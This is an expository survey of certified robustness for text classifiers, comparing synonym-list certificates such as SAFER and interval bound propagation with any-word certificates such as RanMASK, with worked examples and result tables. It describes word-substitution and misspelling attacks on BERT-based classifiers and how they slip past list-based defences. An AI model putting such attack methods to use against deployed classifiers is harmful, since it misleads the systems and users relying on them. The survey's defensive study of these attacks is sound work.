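# Certified robustness for text when the attacker may replace any word

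## What a robustness certificate for text promises

A text classifier assigns a text to one of a fixed number of categories, for example a film review to "positive" or "negative". A robustness certificate for such a classifier is a proof that no allowed change to a given text alters the predicted label. The guarantee depends on which changes are allowed. Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, let an attacker replace words at every position at once, but only with entries from a synonym list. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, present RanMASK, a method that allows any replacement word, but only at a few positions. Both groups call their classifiers certified robust, but the two guarantees cover very different sets of texts.

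### Surviving known attacks and proving that none succeeds

Neural classifiers that do well on ordinary text often misclassify text that someone has edited to cause errors. Zeng and colleagues describe a sentiment classifier, built on the pretrained language model BERT, that labels "The tenderness of the piece is still intact" as positive but switches to negative when "untouched" replaces "intact". Misspellings can also cause errors, as when the same classifier labels "A w0rthwhile way to spend two hours" as negative.

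Programs can search for such edits. Ye and colleagues ran one, published by Jin and colleagues in 2020, against an undefended BERT classifier for IMDB film reviews. Its accuracy fell from 91% to 20.1%.

The obvious defence is to train the classifier on attacked texts and then attack it again. Even if accuracy holds up, a different search may find damaging edits that this one missed. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, note that stronger attackers later broke many such defences for images. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, raise the same problem with attackers who know the defence and adapt to it.

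A certificate covers every text in the attack set, meaning all the altered texts that the attacker could submit in place of the original, including any that no existing program can find. Ye and colleagues certify 87.35% of IMDB reviews for a BERT classifier that uses their defence. Apart from a small sampling error, no attack limited to the same synonym lists can push accuracy below that figure.

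For a given classifier and attack set, accuracy under a known attack is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and certified accuracy is a lower bound. There is usually a gap between the two. Most practical certification methods are what Cohen and colleagues call conservative, meaning that they either prove that no successful attack exists or reach no conclusion, so a text without a certificate may still be safe.

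### Two attack sets on one sentence

A text X = x₁, …, x_L is a sequence of L words. The Hamming distance between two texts of equal length is the number of positions at which they differ. For example, "I really like the movie" and "I truly like this movie" have a Hamming distance of 2 because they differ at the second and fourth words. Hamming distance is undefined for texts of different lengths, so certificates that allow for added or dropped words use edit distance instead, which is the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other.

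In a synonym-list attack, each word x has a synonym set S(x), fixed in advance, which contains x itself. The attacker may change up to R words:

A_syn(X) = { X′ : X′ differs from X at no more than R positions, and x′ᵢ ∈ S(xᵢ) for every i }

R can be as large as L, which lets the attacker replace every word at once, and Ye and colleagues mainly study that case. They also assume that the lists are symmetric, so if "film" is on the list for "movie", then "movie" is on the list for "film".

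An any-word attack drops the lists and keeps only a limit d on the number of changes:

A_any(X) = { X′ : X′ differs from X at no more than d positions }

Zeng and colleagues' definition also requires the altered text to stay close enough in meaning to the original that its true label is the same, which would exclude "I really hate the movie". But they compute certificates from quantities that depend on how many words change, not on similarity of meaning, so the set without this requirement is the relevant one.

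Suppose the synonym sets for "I really like the movie" are {really, truly, genuinely}, {like, love, enjoy} and {movie, film}, "I" and "the" have no synonyms, and the language has 10,000 words. The table counts the texts in each attack set, including the original.

| Words the attacker may change | Synonym-list attack | Any-word attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 49,996 |
| 2 | 14 | 999,850,006 |
| 3 | 18 | about 10¹³ |
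| 5 (the whole text) | 18 | 10²⁰ |

With R = L, the synonym-list count is the product of the sizes of the synonym sets, here 1 × 3 × 3 × 1 × 2 = 18. For a vocabulary of V words, the any-word count is the sum of C(L, j) × (V − 1)ʲ over j from 0 to d, where C(L, j) is the number of ways to choose j positions out of L. This count is too low if the attacker may also invent misspellings such as "fo0tba1l".

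The any-word set is far larger than the synonym-list set but does not always contain it. "I truly love the film" changes three words, each to a listed synonym, so it is in the synonym-list set with R = 5 but not in the any-word set with d = 2. "I truly like this movie" is in the any-word set but not in the synonym-list set, because "this" is not a listed synonym for "the".

The bottom row of the table shows why any-word certificates keep d small. An attacker who may change all five words to anything can produce any five-word text, so a certificate against that attacker would require the classifier to give every five-word text the same label. A synonym-list certificate can set R = L without this requirement, because the lists limit which words the attacker can substitute.

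A certificate's certified cardinality is the number of distinct texts it covers. *CERT-ED* (2024) plots certified accuracy against this number to compare certificates based on Hamming distance with those based on edit distance.

### Randomized smoothing

One could certify the example above against synonyms by running the classifier on all 18 texts, but this quickly becomes infeasible as texts get longer. A 100-word review with five choices for each word has 5¹⁰⁰ variants, about 8 × 10⁶⁹.

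Randomized smoothing avoids the enumeration by changing the classifier. It begins with a base classifier f, which can be any model because the guarantee of Cohen and colleagues assumes nothing about its internal structure. Given a text X, the method generates random variants Z and uses f to label each one. In SAFER, a variant replaces each word with a random choice from a set of related words. In RanMASK, a variant hides a random selection of words, and the masking rate ρ is the share it hides. Developers usually train f on such variants, since a model trained only on clean text tends to do badly on damaged text.

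Each label c then has a vote share, the probability that f gives that label to a random variant:

p_c(X) = P( f(Z) = c )

The smoothed classifier g returns the label with the largest share. Zeng and colleagues illustrate this with "I truly like this movie" and five copies, each with two words hidden. Their base classifier labels three copies positive, one negative and one neutral, so the estimated shares are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5, and the smoothed prediction is "positive".

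Voting makes a proof possible because an attacker who changes a few words leaves many of the random variants unchanged. Suppose each variant keeps two words out of five and hides the rest. There are ten ways to choose the two words, and any given word is hidden in six of them. If the attacker changes one word, the six variants that hide it stay the same, so f gives each the same label as before. Only the other four votes can change, so no label's share of the vote can move by more than 0.4.

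Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, prove the general version of this for images in which an attacker may set a few pixels to any value. Write Δ for the most that a vote share can move under any attack in the attack set, and p_A for the share of the top label on the original text. If

p_A − Δ > 1/2

then the top label keeps a majority whatever the attacker does. In the five-word example the top share would have to exceed 0.9. How large Δ is depends on the attack set and on the kind of noise, which is where the choice between synonyms and arbitrary words enters the arithmetic.

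### The sampling step

Computing p_A exactly would require running f on every possible variant, and a 100-word text with 90 words hidden has about 1.7 × 10¹³ variants. Practical methods instead run f on a sample of variants and use a lower confidence bound on p_A.

The usual bound is the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound. Suppose the classifier assigns the top label to n_A of n random variants, and let α be a small chosen error probability. The bound is the value of p at which a label with true share p would appear at least n_A times with probability exactly α. It equals the α-quantile of a beta distribution with parameters n_A and n − n_A + 1.

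With α = 0.05 and the three positive votes out of five, the observed share is 0.6 but the lower bound is only 0.189. This is below one half, so five copies cannot certify even the prediction on the unaltered text. With 3,000 positive votes out of 5,000, the observed share is still 0.6, but the lower bound rises to 0.588, which would be enough for a certificate if Δ were below 0.088.

More samples help up to a point. If all n variants vote the same way, the bound is α^(1/n), as Cohen and colleagues point out, which comes to 0.9994 for 5,000 votes at α = 0.05. The bound never reaches 1, so any finite sample can certify only a limited radius. Ye and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality instead, with 5,000 samples and an error probability of 0.01. For a two-label task, this subtracts about 0.046 from the observed margin between the two shares.

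Cohen and colleagues take two separate samples for each input. In their experiments, they use 100 draws to guess the top label, then 100,000 fresh draws to compute a lower bound on that label's share. Using the same sample for both steps would need a more careful calculation. If the bound is one half or less, the procedure abstains and issues no certificate.

The certificate holds with probability at least 1 − α over the random draws, regardless of the attacker's skill. Cohen and colleagues set α to 0.001, while Zeng and colleagues use 0.05. Zeng and colleagues test 1,000 texts from each dataset, so the expected number of false certificates could be as high as 50 per dataset. Because some certificates may be false, Cohen and colleagues call the share that their procedure certifies the "approximate" certified accuracy. They derive a correction for it but find the difference negligible when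 α is small.

A second catch is that the proof concerns the ideal smoothed classifier g, with its exact vote shares. A deployed system has to estimate g's answer from a finite sample each time someone submits a text, and that estimate has its own chance of error. Levine and Feizi keep the two failure rates separate. Cohen and colleagues add that an attacker inside the certified radius may be able to push the vote close to a tie, so that the system often abstains even though g's answer has not changed.

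### Radius, certified accuracy and the median

The certified radius of a text is the largest number of changes for which the method proves the prediction stays the same. A radius of 0 means the method has proved nothing about altered texts. If the smoothed classifier gets the original text wrong, Levine and Feizi record "not applicable", since proving that a wrong answer is stable is no use.

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test texts that the classifier labels correctly and with a certified radius of at least r. A synonym-list attack with R = L has only one attack set per text, so each text either has a certificate or doesn't, and the result is a single percentage, such as the 87.35% for IMDB.

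The median certified radius is the median over the test set, counting every misclassified text as minus infinity. It equals the largest r at which certified accuracy is at least 50%.

Here are five invented texts and two invented classifiers.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Radius of text 1 | misclassified | misclassified |
| Radius of text 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Radius of text 3 | 4 | 1 |
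| Radius of text 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Radius of text 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Certified accuracy at 0 changes | 80% | 80% |
| Certified accuracy at 1 change | 60% | 80% |
| Certified accuracy at 2 changes | 60% | 40% |
| Certified accuracy at 4 changes | 60% | 0% |
| Median certified radius | 4 | 1 |

Someone who expects one-word attacks should prefer B, which protects every text that it classifies correctly. The median clearly favors A because it depends only on the middle text. It would stay at 4 if text 5 had a radius of 60 or if text 2 were also misclassified. Certified accuracy at one change has the opposite weakness, since it doesn't show that A's protection extends much further.

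The median certified radius also mixes robustness with accuracy. On ImageNet, a large image collection, one of Levine and Feizi's classifiers has an accuracy of 61% and a median certified radius of 16 pixels, but the median is 33 pixels among the images it classifies correctly. When a classifier gets more than half of the texts wrong, there is no median to report. This happened to Zeng and colleagues on SST2, a set of short film-review sentences, where their classifier's accuracy was 49.6% with 90% of the words hidden.

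## The case for a fixed synonym list

If an attacker changes "I really like the movie" to "I really hate the movie", a classifier should change its label from "positive" to "negative". A certificate guarantees one label for every text in the attack set, so supporters of synonym lists argue that the set should contain only texts that deserve that label. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, describe the changes they allow as label-preserving. Ye and colleagues expect a human reader to find the same meaning in every text that their attacker can write.

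On this view, the kind of change matters more than the number of changes. If every replacement keeps the meaning, a review with fifty replacements still means the same thing, and the classifier should still label it correctly. Jia and colleagues compare this to attacks that slightly alter every pixel in an image. The argument depends on the quality of the list, since fifty near-synonyms could together change the tone even if no single one does.

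### From an attack to an attack set

The synonym lists come from a program for fooling classifiers, described in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018). The program uses a genetic algorithm, which starts with a population of altered texts and repeatedly changes and combines them in search of one that the classifier gets wrong. To find replacements for a word, it looks up the word's eight nearest neighbours among word vectors, which are lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together. Ordinary word vectors often put "good" near "bad" because people use the two in similar sentences, so the program uses "counter-fitted" vectors, adjusted to place antonyms far apart.

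Two filters remove poor replacements. A neighbour must lie within a set distance of the original word, and the swap must not make the text much less likely under a language model. The version of the attack in *TextAttack*, a software library by Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), sets the maximum distance at 0.5 and lets the attacker change at most 20% of the words. According to Jia and colleagues, human judges found that the altered texts resembled the originals and kept their labels.

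Jia and colleagues turned this attack into a fixed attack set. The original program looks up neighbours again after every swap, so one swap can permit or forbid another, and repeated swaps can replace a word with one of unrelated meaning. Jia and colleagues instead fix each word's list from the original text and allow one replacement per position, at any number of positions. A typical IMDB review then has about 10³¹ variants, and the largest attack set in their data has 10²⁷¹.

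Their error analysis gives a practical reason not to cap the number of changed words. Some reviews fooled an ordinary classifier after a tiny change, such as replacing "found" with "discovered" in "I've finally found a movie worse than". Others needed many more changes, and one needed 15. A certificate for two or three changes wouldn't have covered that case.

### Interval bounds on a word's synonyms

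Jia and colleagues certify all these variants at once with interval bound propagation, a method from image classification. For each position, the method finds the smallest box containing the vectors of all the allowed words. It then calculates, layer by layer, the lowest and highest value that each unit of the network could take if the input lay anywhere in the boxes.

Take the word "like" with the synonyms "love" and "enjoy", and give each an invented vector of two numbers, (v₁, v₂). The network has two units and a final score:

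unit 1 = max(0, 2v₁ − v₂ − 0.5)

unit 2 = max(0, v₁ + v₂ − 0.5)

score = unit 2 − unit 1

The label is "positive" if the score is above zero.

| | Vector | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| like | (0.5, 0.4) | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| love | (0.9, 0.8) | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| enjoy | (0.7, 0.5) | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Interval bound | 0.5 to 0.9, 0.4 to 0.8 | 0 to 0.9 | 0.4 to 1.2 | −0.5 to 1.2 |

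Over a box, a weighted sum can differ from its value at the midpoint by at most the total of each half-width times the absolute value of its weight. For unit 1, the value at the midpoint (0.7, 0.6) is 0.3. Both half-widths are 0.2 and the weights have absolute values 2 and 1, so the sum can move by 0.6 either way, from −0.3 to 0.9. Taking the maximum with zero changes the range to 0 to 0.9.

All three words give a positive score, so this small network is robust to every allowed swap. But the interval for the score extends below zero, so the method can't certify the network. One cause is that the box contains points that don't match any word. Unit 1 reaches 0.9 only at the corner (0.9, 0.4), and none of the three words is there. The other cause is that the last step combines the lowest value of unit 2 with the highest value of unit 1, although no single word produces both.

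The method is loose but very fast, because the boxes for all the positions go through the network together and one calculation covers every combination of synonyms. Jia and colleagues certified 1,000 reviews in 5 seconds, while the genetic attack took more than 3 hours on the same reviews.

Looseness is less of a problem if the network learns to keep its intervals narrow. Jia and colleagues trained their network to reduce a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and the worst loss the intervals allow, gradually enlarging the boxes during training. The network also learned to transform the word vectors before the boxes were drawn, so that synonyms would fit into smaller boxes. Without that step, none of their convolutional networks (CNNs) exceeded 52.2% certified accuracy on development data.

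The results for a CNN on 1,000 IMDB test reviews were as follows.

| Training | Accuracy under the genetic attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| With added random synonym variants | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| With interval bounds | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The third network's true robust accuracy lies between 74.2% and 75.0%, an unusually narrow range. The tradeoff was that accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 89% to 81%.

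Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, applied the same method to an attacker who may make only a few swaps. A box around every position would be larger than necessary, because it would include texts with every word changed. They instead take the vector x₀ of the original sentence and the vectors p of all sentences that differ from it by one swap. To allow δ swaps, they move each p directly away from x₀ to δ times its original distance. When δ = 2, a sentence that combines the swaps behind p and p′ has the vector x₀ + (p − x₀) + (p′ − x₀). This is halfway between the two moved points, so the region spanned by the moved points contains it.

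Huang and colleagues used sentences short enough to check the certificates by brute force. On SST, the film-review sentences that Zeng and colleagues also use, three synonym swaps produce at most 5,136 variants of a sentence, and Huang and colleagues tested their classifiers on all of them. Accuracy against the worst variant was 69.8% with ordinary training, 74.6% with training on attacked texts, and 76.5% with interval training. The differences were far larger when the attacker could instead make up to three keyboard typos. Training on attacked texts gave 74.9% accuracy against the attack used in training, but in the exhaustive check it gave 25.8%, compared with 73.1% for interval training.

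Both groups used small networks. The intervals widen at each layer, as they did between the units and the score in the example. Jia and colleagues worked out interval formulas for attention, the operation at the core of BERT, but the resulting bounds for a deep attention network would have been too loose to prove anything. Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, later tried interval bounds on BERT and report no usable result, which they attribute to the intervals growing exponentially with depth.

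Ye and colleagues point to another obstacle. The method needs one vector for each word, and BERT splits many words into smaller pieces.

### Random substitution in SAFER

SAFER avoids both problems because it needs only the labels that the classifier gives to random variants of a text, not access to the classifier's internals. The main task is to choose the variants so that a text and its altered version share most of them.

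Ye and colleagues first build the synonym sets from counter-fitted word vectors, which they process further to separate synonyms from antonyms. They put a word x′ in the synonym set S(x) if the cosine similarity between the vectors for x and x′ is at least 0.8. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and its maximum is 1.

The defender samples from a different and usually larger set. Let B(x) be the set of all words that can be reached from x by moving repeatedly from a word to one of its listed synonyms. The perturbation set P(x) contains the K words in B(x) most similar to x, or all of B(x) if it has fewer than K words. Ye and colleagues use K = 100 unless they say otherwise. SAFER draws the replacement for each word x independently and uniformly from P(x).

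Suppose K = 4, and the perturbation sets of "movie" and "film" are

P(movie) = {movie, film, picture, flick}

P(film) = {film, movie, picture, footage}

They share three words out of four. If the attacker replaces "movie" with "film", three quarters of the noise at that position stays the same. The overlap of a word is this share for the attacker's most damaging choice of synonym:

q(x) = the minimum over x′ in S(x) of |P(x) ∩ P(x′)| / |P(x)|

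where the vertical bars count the words in a set. The theorem needs a word and its synonyms to have perturbation sets of equal size. The construction guarantees this, because a word and its synonyms belong to the same chain.

Now suppose the attacker changes several words. A random variant of the original text could also have come from the altered text only if the word at every changed position lies in the shared part of the two perturbation sets. SAFER draws each position independently, so the probability of this is the product of the overlaps. A shared variant is equally likely under both texts, so, as with hidden words, only the remaining variants can move the vote. If the attacker may change R words, the worst choice is the R words with the smallest overlaps, q₍₁₎ to q₍R₎. Theorem 1 of Ye and colleagues states that no label's vote share can then move by more than

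Δ = 1 − q₍₁₎ × q₍₂₎ × … × q₍R₎

With two changeable words of overlap 3/4, Δ is 1 − 9/16, or about 0.44.

An attack can take up to Δ from the top label and give up to Δ to the runner-up. If p_A and p_B are their vote shares on the original text, the prediction is certain to survive when

p_A − p_B > 2Δ

With two labels, this condition is the same as the earlier one, p_A − Δ > 1/2. With more labels, it can certify additional texts, because the runner-up's share may be much smaller than the total share of all labels other than the top one.

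Ye and colleagues also prove that their bound is the best possible given only p_A and p_B. For any such pair of vote shares, they construct a base classifier (Theorem 2) that has exactly those shares on the original text and loses as much as the bound allows under the worst attack. It favours the top label on variants that only the original text can produce and gives the runner-up's label to variants that only the altered text can produce. The theorem again assumes perturbation sets of equal size. A trained network's mistakes are unlikely to follow this worst-case pattern, but a better bound would require more information about the network.

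### Why every word can change at once

The product of the overlaps shrinks quickly as more words change. Even if the classifier gives every variant of a text the same label, a certificate requires Δ to be below one half. Ignoring sampling error, that allows at most six changed words with an overlap of 0.9 each, or 68 with an overlap of 0.99. IMDB reviews can be hundreds of words long, so a certificate with R = L is possible only if most of the words have an overlap of exactly 1.

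Words whose whole chain fits within K meet this requirement. Suppose the chain for "movie" contains only "movie", "film" and "picture", and K is 100. The entire chain is then the perturbation set for each of the three words, so replacing "movie" with "film" changes neither the distribution of random variants nor the vote. The overlap is 1, and multiplying by 1 leaves Δ unchanged. Words without synonyms also have an overlap of 1, since their chain contains only the word itself. The attacker can therefore replace any number of words with short chains without weakening the certificate, because only words on chains longer than K can increase Δ.

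Jia and colleagues had considered a simpler version of this idea, in which the classifier treats all the words on a chain as the same word, so no synonym swap can affect it. They rejected it after looking at the chains in their lists, which cover a vocabulary of 50,000 words. One chain contained 19,122 words, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". A classifier that can't tell these apart is of little use for film reviews. Another 24,389 words had no neighbours.

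SAFER's limit K is a compromise between merging whole chains and keeping words distinct. Raising K lets more chains fit inside their words' perturbation sets and makes those sets overlap more on longer chains. It also replaces words with less similar ones, so the base classifier receives text that is more damaged. Ye and colleagues measured both effects with a CNN on IMDB.

| K | Accuracy on unaltered text | Certified accuracy | Difference |
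|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.47% | 65.58% | 22.89 points |
| 50 | 88.48% | 77.32% | 11.16 points |
| 100 | 88.09% | 81.16% | 6.93 points |
| 250 | 84.83% | 79.98% | 4.85 points |
| 1000 | 67.54% | 65.13% | 2.41 points |

Up to K = 100, the extra noise barely lowers accuracy on unaltered text and raises certified accuracy by more than 15 points. At K = 1000 the classifier is almost completely stable, but it gets about a third of the reviews wrong.

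### The results in 2020

Ye and colleagues compared SAFER with both interval methods, which they retrained on their own synonym sets. The attacker could change every word. They tested on random samples of 1,250 IMDB reviews and 6,500 Amazon reviews. The Amazon reviews had five possible labels.

| Method | Classifier | IMDB | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds, Huang and colleagues (2019) | CNN | 78.74% | 12.36% |
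| Interval bounds, Jia and colleagues | CNN | 79.74% | 14.00% |
| SAFER | CNN | 81.16% | 24.92% |
| SAFER | Character-level CNN | 82.03% | not reported |
| SAFER | BERT | 87.35% | not reported |

With the same type of network, SAFER's lead on IMDB was only 1.42 points. The standard error of a score near 81% on 1,250 reviews is about 1.1 points, so the lead could be partly due to chance. Most of SAFER's advantage on IMDB came from being able to use BERT, which raised certified accuracy by another 6 points.

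SAFER's lead on Amazon is much larger than the sampling error, but all three scores are poor. One of the five labels must account for at least 20% of the test reviews, so a classifier that always returned that label would be perfectly robust and have a certified accuracy of at least 20%. Both interval methods did worse than that, and SAFER did at most about 5 points better.

### Later work on synonym lists

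Zhao and colleagues outperformed SAFER in 2022 with CISS, which combines interval bounds and random noise. A small network first converts the text into a vector, and interval bounds limit how far any combination of synonyms can move that vector. CISS then adds random noise to copies of the vector and passes them to BERT. The interval calculation ends before BERT, so BERT's depth doesn't affect the bounds. CISS certifies the text if the vote among the noisy copies is secure over a distance at least as large as the interval limit. The attacker can still change any number of words, but only to synonyms on the list.

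They used the lists of Jia and colleagues without the language-model filter and tested the older methods on the same lists. Counting the earlier results, one method can have up to three certified accuracies on IMDB.

| Method | Lists of Ye and colleagues | Lists of Jia and colleagues, with filter | Lists of Jia and colleagues, no filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds, CNN | 79.74% | 74.2% | 68.60% |
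| SAFER, BERT | 87.35% | not reported | 69.20% |
| CISS, BERT | not reported | not reported | 76.45% |

SAFER's score fell by 18 points between the first column and the last. Some of that drop may come from differences in training and sampling, since Zhao and colleagues reran SAFER themselves and allowed an error probability of 0.001 per text instead of 0.01. But they also describe the lists as more complicated than SAFER's own, and say that SAFER's noise links words with unrelated meanings. The chain of 19,122 words that Jia and colleagues found fits that explanation, because no usable K could contain it. On YELP, a second collection of reviews, CISS certified 90.58%, against 83.81% for interval bounds and 80.63% for SAFER.

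"Certified against synonym substitution" can mean different things depending on the synonym lists used. SAFER's 87.35% is the highest certified figure for IMDB, but CISS did better, at 76.45%, when Zhao and colleagues used the same lists for both methods.

A more recent method limits how sensitive the network is to its input. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, define a growth bound matrix M for a network, or part of one, with inputs x₁, x₂, … and outputs F₁, F₂, …. The entry Mᵢⱼ is at least as large as the steepest slope of output i with respect to input j, anywhere in the input range. If an attack changes each input j by δⱼ, then output i can change by no more than

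Mᵢ₁|δ₁| + Mᵢ₂|δ₂| + …

For unit 1 in the earlier example, the entries are the sizes of its weights, 2 and 1. Replacing "like" with "love" changes both inputs by 0.4, so the bound allows unit 1 to change by 1.2, but it actually changes by 0.4. The bound is loose, much as the interval was, because it ignores how the two changes partly cancel.

Bouri and Saoud train networks with a penalty on the sum of the entries of M, which makes the outputs less sensitive to every input. They derive M for CNNs and for two kinds of network that read text word by word, LSTMs and S4. The LSTM matrix covers a single step, so a proof about a whole review would also have to follow the change through all the later steps. Training a bidirectional LSTM takes 25 seconds per pass through the IMDB data, compared with almost 5 minutes with interval bounds.

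One paper claims 84.3% "certified robust accuracy" on IMDB, about 16.7 points above interval bounds. In its results table, however, 84.3% is the accuracy of the paper's networks under one particular attack, PSO. The 16.7 points are the gap to the interval-trained LSTM, which scores 67.6% under the same attack and 76.8% under another, PWWS. The paper defines two measures for its experiments, accuracy on unaltered text and accuracy under attack, and neither is a certified accuracy. The paper's inequality could support certificates, but the 84.3% was not computed from any, so it can't be ranked against the certified figures for SAFER or CISS.

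### Words outside the list

All these certificates assume that the defender knows which replacements the attacker will use. Bouri and Saoud call this unrealistic, because nothing forces an attacker to use the defender's synonyms. Ye and colleagues also acknowledge this limit, and leave attacks from outside the list to future work. They suggest adding an "out-of-vocabulary" token to every word's synonym set, a remedy they call naive. Classifiers with a fixed vocabulary use this token for any word outside it.

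The remedy would cover a misspelling that the classifier reads as an unknown word, but not a familiar word missing from the list, such as "hate" in place of "like".

It would also undo the arrangement that makes R = L practical. Synonym sets in SAFER are symmetric, so the token would be a synonym of every word and would link any two words, such as "good" and "bad", in two steps. The whole vocabulary would then form a single chain. With K = 100, no word's chain would fit inside its perturbation set, and even words that previously had no synonyms could lower the product of overlaps.

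## The case for allowing any replacement word

Supporters of any-word certificates conclude that the defender should do without synonym lists and limit only the number of changed words.

### Who chooses the synonyms

Zeng and colleagues argue that a defender can't control the attacker's synonym table and usually can't know what is in it. Attack programs find replacements in different ways. TextFooler, by Jin and colleagues, considers up to 50 of each word's nearest neighbours in an embedding space. BERT-Attack uses a language model to suggest words that fit the sentence, so its candidates change with the context. DeepWordBug misspells words by replacing, scrambling or deleting characters.

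A certificate based on synonym lists does not apply if even one replacement is missing from the lists. For example, if the list for "movie" contains only "film", the certificate does not cover an attacker who replaces "movie" with "flick" or "m0vie".

Moon, Joty and colleagues (2023) make the same objection in *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications*, and their experiments suggest that it matters in practice. They attacked 1,000 IMDB reviews with three programs, which take their synonyms from counter-fitted word vectors, the dictionary WordNet and BERT. A BERT classifier trained with SAFER had an average accuracy of 31.0% under these attacks, while Ye and colleagues had certified an accuracy of 87.35% for theirs. The two groups trained their classifiers separately and tested different reviews, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But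 the 56-point gap is hard to explain unless many of the successful attacks used words outside SAFER's lists.

A limit on the number of changed words is easier to state and to vary than a list of allowed replacements, though arguably a defender can't enforce either one. Zeng and colleagues assume that the attacker changes relatively few words, but the classifier failed on one of the reviews that Jia and colleagues studied only after 15 changes. A defender can report the certified radius of each text and let users judge whether real attackers would stay within it.

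### From hidden pixels to hidden words

RanMASK is based on randomized ablation, Levine and Feizi's defence for image classifiers. Randomized ablation hides all but k randomly chosen pixels in each variant of an image.

RanMASK does the same with words, keeping k of the h words in a text. Texts vary in length, so Zeng and colleagues fix the masking rate ρ and set k to h − ρh, rounded to a whole number.

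The classifier must tell a hidden item from a real one. Levine and Feizi had to invent a code for this, representing a grey value s between 0 and 1 by the pair (s, 1 − s) and a hidden pixel by (0, 0), which no grey value produces. BERT and its successor RoBERTa already have a mask token, because their pretraining includes guessing hidden words from context. Zeng and colleagues therefore expected these models to cope well with masked text, and trained them further on texts masked at the rate ρ.

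To certify a text, RanMASK draws two samples of masked copies, as Cohen and colleagues do. It uses 1,000 copies to find the winning label and 5,000 more to bound that label's vote share. If the label is correct, RanMASK then increases d, the number of changed words, one at a time until the proof fails.

### How far a vote share can fall

Let D be the set of d positions that the attacker changes, and H the set of k positions that a random variant keeps. The vote share of label c has two parts:

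p_c(X) = P( f gives c, and H contains no position in D ) + P( f gives c, and H contains at least one position in D )

In the first part, the variant hides every changed word. The original text X and the altered text X′ then give the same masked text, which f labels the same way, so this part is equal for both. The second part lies between zero and the probability that H contains a changed position. The vote share therefore changes by at most that probability.

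There are C(h, k) equally likely choices of H, and C(h − d, k) of them avoid all the changed positions. This gives

Δ = 1 − C(h − d, k) / C(h, k)

For the five-word example with two words kept and one changed, the formula gives 1 − 6/10, the 0.4 found earlier by counting.

Suppose a text has 40 words, 90% of them are hidden, so that h = 40 and k = 4, and the top label has a vote share of 0.95. There are 91,390 ways to choose the four visible words.

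| Words changed | Choices that avoid them | Δ | 0.95 − Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82,251 | 0.100 | 0.850 |
| 2 | 73,815 | 0.192 | 0.758 |
| 3 | 66,045 | 0.277 | 0.673 |
| 4 | 58,905 | 0.355 | 0.595 |
| 5 | 52,360 | 0.427 | 0.523 |
| 6 | 46,376 | 0.493 | 0.457 |

The last column must exceed one half, so the certified radius is 5. A radius of 6 would require a vote share above 0.9925. In practice, the 0.95 must be the lower confidence bound, so the label must win about 95.5% of 5,000 copies. Levine and Feizi use Δ unchanged, as the table does, but Zeng and colleagues multiply it by a correction factor β, which makes their published radii larger.

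With more than two labels, comparing the top two shares, as SAFER does, can certify more word changes. Suppose the top label has a share of 0.70 and three others have 0.10 each. The majority rule requires Δ below 0.20, which allows two changes in the 40-word text, while SAFER's rule requires 2Δ below 0.60, which allows three. But as Levine and Feizi point out, comparing shares requires confidence bounds that hold for all the shares at once, and with many labels the extra sampling error can cancel the gain.

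*Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) derives an almost tight guarantee for randomized ablation. As with SAFER's bound, little improvement is possible using the vote shares alone. The paper also extends the guarantee to systems that return several labels instead of one.

### Why the replacement word doesn't matter

The formula for Δ contains only h, k and d, so it doesn't depend on which replacement words the attacker chooses. RanMASK chooses which positions to hide without looking at the words, so an attacker can't make a changed word more likely to be visible. Whenever a changed word is visible, the proof assumes that the top label loses that vote. No replacement can do more damage than that, so "untouched", "hate" and "fo0tba1l" each count as one change.

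A certificate that allows any replacement word covers misspellings without special treatment. BERT may split "fo0tba1l" into several pieces, but RanMASK hides whole words, so it hides all the pieces together. The certificate doesn't cover changing "football" to "foot ball", because that adds a word to the text.

In a 2021 preprint, Zeng and colleagues defined the attack only by the number of words changed. In the version published in 2023, they added a condition on similarity of meaning, but the proof doesn't use it.

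Zeng and colleagues offer another intuition for why masking works, which is that an attack often needs all its changed words to fool the classifier, and random masking usually removes at least one. In their example, the attacker changes "grades" to "scores" and "football" to "fo0tba1l" in "Season grades for every college football team this fall", and the defender hides three of the nine words. Of the 84 possible masked versions, 35 show both changed words, 42 show one and 7 show neither. If the attack fails whenever one of its words is missing, 49 of the 84 are safe.

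Only the 7 of 84 variants that show neither changed word are guaranteed to keep their classification, since a single changed word might fool the classifier. Δ is therefore 77/84, or 0.92, and even a unanimous vote cannot certify robustness to two changes. If the defender hides eight of the nine words instead, Δ falls to 2/9, or 0.22. Light masking may defeat many known attacks, but to prove robustness to even a few arbitrary changes, the defender must hide most of the text.

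### How much the classifier can do without

Levine and Feizi measured this tradeoff on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each.

| Pixels kept | Accuracy | Median certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32.32% | none |
| 20 | 90.29% | 3 |
| 45 | 96.72% | 8 |
| 100 | 98.75% | 4 |

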